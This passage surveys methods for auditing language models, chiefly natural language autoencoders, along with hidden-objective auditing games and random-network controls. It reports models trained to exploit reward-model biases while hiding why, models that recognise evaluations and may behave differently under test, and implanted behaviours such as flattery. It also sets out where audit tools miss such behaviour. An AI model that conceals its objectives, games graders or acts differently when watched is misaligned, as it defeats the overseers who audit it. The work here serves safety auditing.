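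Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave differently in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as positive if any of their descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding were positive, although the model never mentioned a test in its output. The figure was 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent for ordinary conversations.

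Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test. The researchers therefore changed the conditions and checked whether the measurements moved as expected:

- They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some differences were within the noise.
- In six tests, they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's hidden states, or subtracted it. Adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate every time.

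This is good evidence that the descriptions correspond to something real. But the 26 percent figure is useful only for comparison with results obtained the same way, because reading more tokens per transcript would probably have raised it.

The researchers also tested whether changing a description could change the model's output. When Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. They replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the hidden state. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

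Anthropic has continued to use the method. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method revealed cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

### Finding a hidden objective

Nobody knew in advance what these audits should find, so it is hard to say how much they missed. Researchers can measure this by training a model to have a problem and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

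Their model's objective was to exploit biases in reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained it on generated documents about a fictional Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to reveal why. It also exploited the other five, and new ones described in a prompt.

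Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this:

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Questions and answers only | More than 70 | No |

A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long fixed list. Teams 1 and 2 used one to find a feature for reward-model biases, which led them to the documents. Team 3 found the documents without looking at the model's internals. It supplied the opening words of the model's answers, let the model continue, and noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It planned to search the training data for those terms, but reached the documents slightly sooner by searching for an invented person's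 name that recurred in the generated texts. Marks and colleagues later found that, on some prompts, an ordinary search by meaning could have found the same documents as the sparse autoencoder.

Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than any particular way of reading the model. About one document in 10,000 discussed the biases, but those documents are easy to find with the right search term. The researchers concede that the game may have been unrealistically easy for teams with data, because the documents stated the key information outright. In a real audit, the training data might not describe the model's objective.

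Team 4's failure is more relevant to stored knowledge. The model could list all 52 biases when asked an ordinary question that named the Oxford study, but Team 4 didn't know to ask it.

The model's behaviour also gives some support to the third premise, that a checked rule predicts untested answers. Someone who knew the objective, but not how the weights encoded it, could have predicted the five biases that the researchers never trained the model to exploit. The prediction was possible because many behaviours shared a cause, which the teams could find through documents and the model's behaviour.

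Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a model from this study to an automated auditor, an AI agent that questioned it and could use tools. Without training data, the auditor found the cause 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when it had a sparse autoencoder. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

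That is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The autoencoder helped it connect the odd behaviours to their cause, but not find many more of them. When the auditor could search the early training data that contained the documents, search alone worked well and adding the autoencoder didn't help.

The descriptions may also include information that the hidden state didn't contain, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model and its own weights also held information about the Oxford study. This possibility greatly weakens any claim about what a particular hidden state represents, though it hardly matters for finding the problem.

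A behavioural tool also did best in a larger comparison from before Anthropic published its autoencoders. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58 percent.

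Tools that read hidden states did worse than this. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent in one of the easier groups of models, but in other groups they helped little or did harm. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could fail to use good evidence that a tool produced. A human auditor might have done better with the same evidence.

### Active states and stored knowledge

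Natural language autoencoders are limited in answering the auditor's first question, what a model stores, because each description covers one hidden state, at one position, on one input. A model might have thousands of facts about Peru in its weights, but a conversation about carrots and rabbits probably won't activate them. To find a false belief about Peru, the auditor has to choose a text that triggers it, which is much the same problem as choosing the right question to ask the model.

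The descriptions can still reveal information that questioning the model does not. Bazzani and Mossing asked an open model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text. So the model had represented this information but couldn't reliably report it. The more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, which leaves less for the method to add.

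The evidence on the second question, how a model will answer untested questions, is discouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts that had produced them, and measured whether the behaviour changed. For example, one model made a coding mistake because of misleading parameter names, so renaming them should have prevented it. They asked another AI model to predict the effect of each edit. It did no better with a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool than by reading the transcript.

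The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never that one caused the other. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. A verified rule would have an advantage here because it specifies what happens when the input changes. Karvonen and colleagues tested mostly simple behaviours. They still consider the tools valuable for studying what a model represents, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

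The third question is whether a change to a model did only what its developers intended. An auditor could compare descriptions from before and after the change, but only on inputs they had chosen. If a knowledge edit damaged an unrelated fact, the auditor would miss the damage unless one of those inputs involved that fact.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so long transcripts have to be sampled, and a sample can miss signs of a problem. If 20 of a response's 2,000 tokens carry such a sign, a random sample of 50 tokens will miss all 20 about 60 percent of the time. Something similar seems to have happened in an evaluation of whether the model would resort to blackmail, where a test was mentioned more often in the model's written reasoning than in the sampled descriptions.

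Audit results also depend on the choice of layer. In the game with the hidden objective, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced descriptions that mentioned some of the individual biases but never the reward models behind them.

### When a description is wrong

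The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several positions. They could show this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check against it. Claims about the model's reasoning might be more or less reliable.

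In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify a hidden state, which can be the case even if the description is false. If the verbaliser named the wrong king whenever a text concerned a certain dynasty, the reconstructor could learn to recover the right vector from the false description.

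In a small experiment, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to compare descriptions of conversations. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60 percent of the time, which could be chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. So the descriptions identified the conversation but gave little help in telling a true account of it from a slightly false one.

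More training doesn't necessarily improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved mathematics problems. Rewarding true claims during a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the training target, so that the verbaliser has to convey the whole range of hidden states that fit a description rather than one reconstructed vector. This slowed the growth of false claims in three families of open models.

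### Explanations of random networks

A more general objection is that probes, geometric structures and written descriptions can all seem to explain a network even when there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it ran so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem. They cite studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods based on interventions gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

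In one experiment, researchers gave film reviews to a randomised version of BERT, an older language model, and a probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. The randomised network had learned nothing about reviews, but it still turned different words into different vectors, so the probe could learn which vectors go with words like "terrible".

Méloux and colleagues propose a simple test:

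1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well its explanation fits.
2. Randomise the weights of the same network and repeat the whole procedure, many times.
3. Count how many of the randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one.

If *k* of *B* randomised networks do at least as well, the estimated probability of a result this good arising from random computation is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

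With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 4.8 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. If one randomised network matches the trained one, *p* rises to 9.5 percent.

This test gave mixed results for three probes. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but no layer was reliably better than the randomised networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. For the locations of places in a small Pythia model, the comparison randomised everything except the embeddings. The embeddings alone contained some geographic information, and the final layers added more than random layers did. Several findings that would otherwise have looked secure therefore failed the test, though others passed.

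The circle of months would fail such a test if a researcher fitted a linear map to all twelve months, because the same method would find the circle in a random network too. A hidden state in a model like Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear map can place twelve vectors at almost any twelve points, including a perfect circle in calendar order. It would be better to fit the map to some of the months and predict where the others fall, or to look for the circle without using the order of the months. A researcher who searched many layers for the best circle would have to search the randomised networks just as thoroughly.

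The choice of which weights to randomise must also suit the claim being tested. Randomising all of them tests whether training produced the structure, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers contributed to it.

Méloux and colleagues call outperforming a random network a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence, and comparison with random networks can't choose between them. For example, rotation and addition would both beat a random network as explanations of how Llama answers questions about months, and researchers needed patching and the pattern of errors to tell them apart. A researcher who claims that a model stores information in a particular structure should therefore name the alternatives and include experiments whose results would differ depending on which structure is correct. If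 several structures still fit, the researcher should report all of them.

This complicates the argument about structure, because Méloux and colleagues consider ordinary testing well defined. A model's accuracy on a given set of questions has one correct value, even if that value is little guide to its accuracy on other questions. A formal proof of accuracy also avoids the problem, because its guarantee holds even if other explanations fit besides the one it relies on.

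### Audits that use geometry

No published audit of a deployed language model appears to have used a geometric structure to find out what the model had stored. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their method, natural language autoencoders, can't currently reveal the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms it uses.

*From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared the behaviour of eight models with their hidden states. When the models had to choose between given words, their choices partly revealed which words had similar hidden states. Free association worked less well. An outside auditor could therefore learn something about a model's geometry without access to its weights. But similar hidden states don't show which facts a model has learned. An auditor who knows that a model places Sydney and Canberra near Australia still can't tell which one it will name as the capital.

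*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that an abstract arrangement appears in hidden states when models make inferences. This is evidence about the states active during a task. The weights might produce them without storing facts in the same arrangement.

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) may be the nearest thing to a geometric audit, although the geometry it deals with is that of technical drawings. It examines whether constraints that a probe can read from a model's hidden states also affect what the model does, with randomised networks and shuffled labels as controls. An audit of stored facts would need the same controls. It would also need a way to find structures that nobody had thought to look for, whereas the researchers who found the circles of months and weekdays already knew what order to expect.
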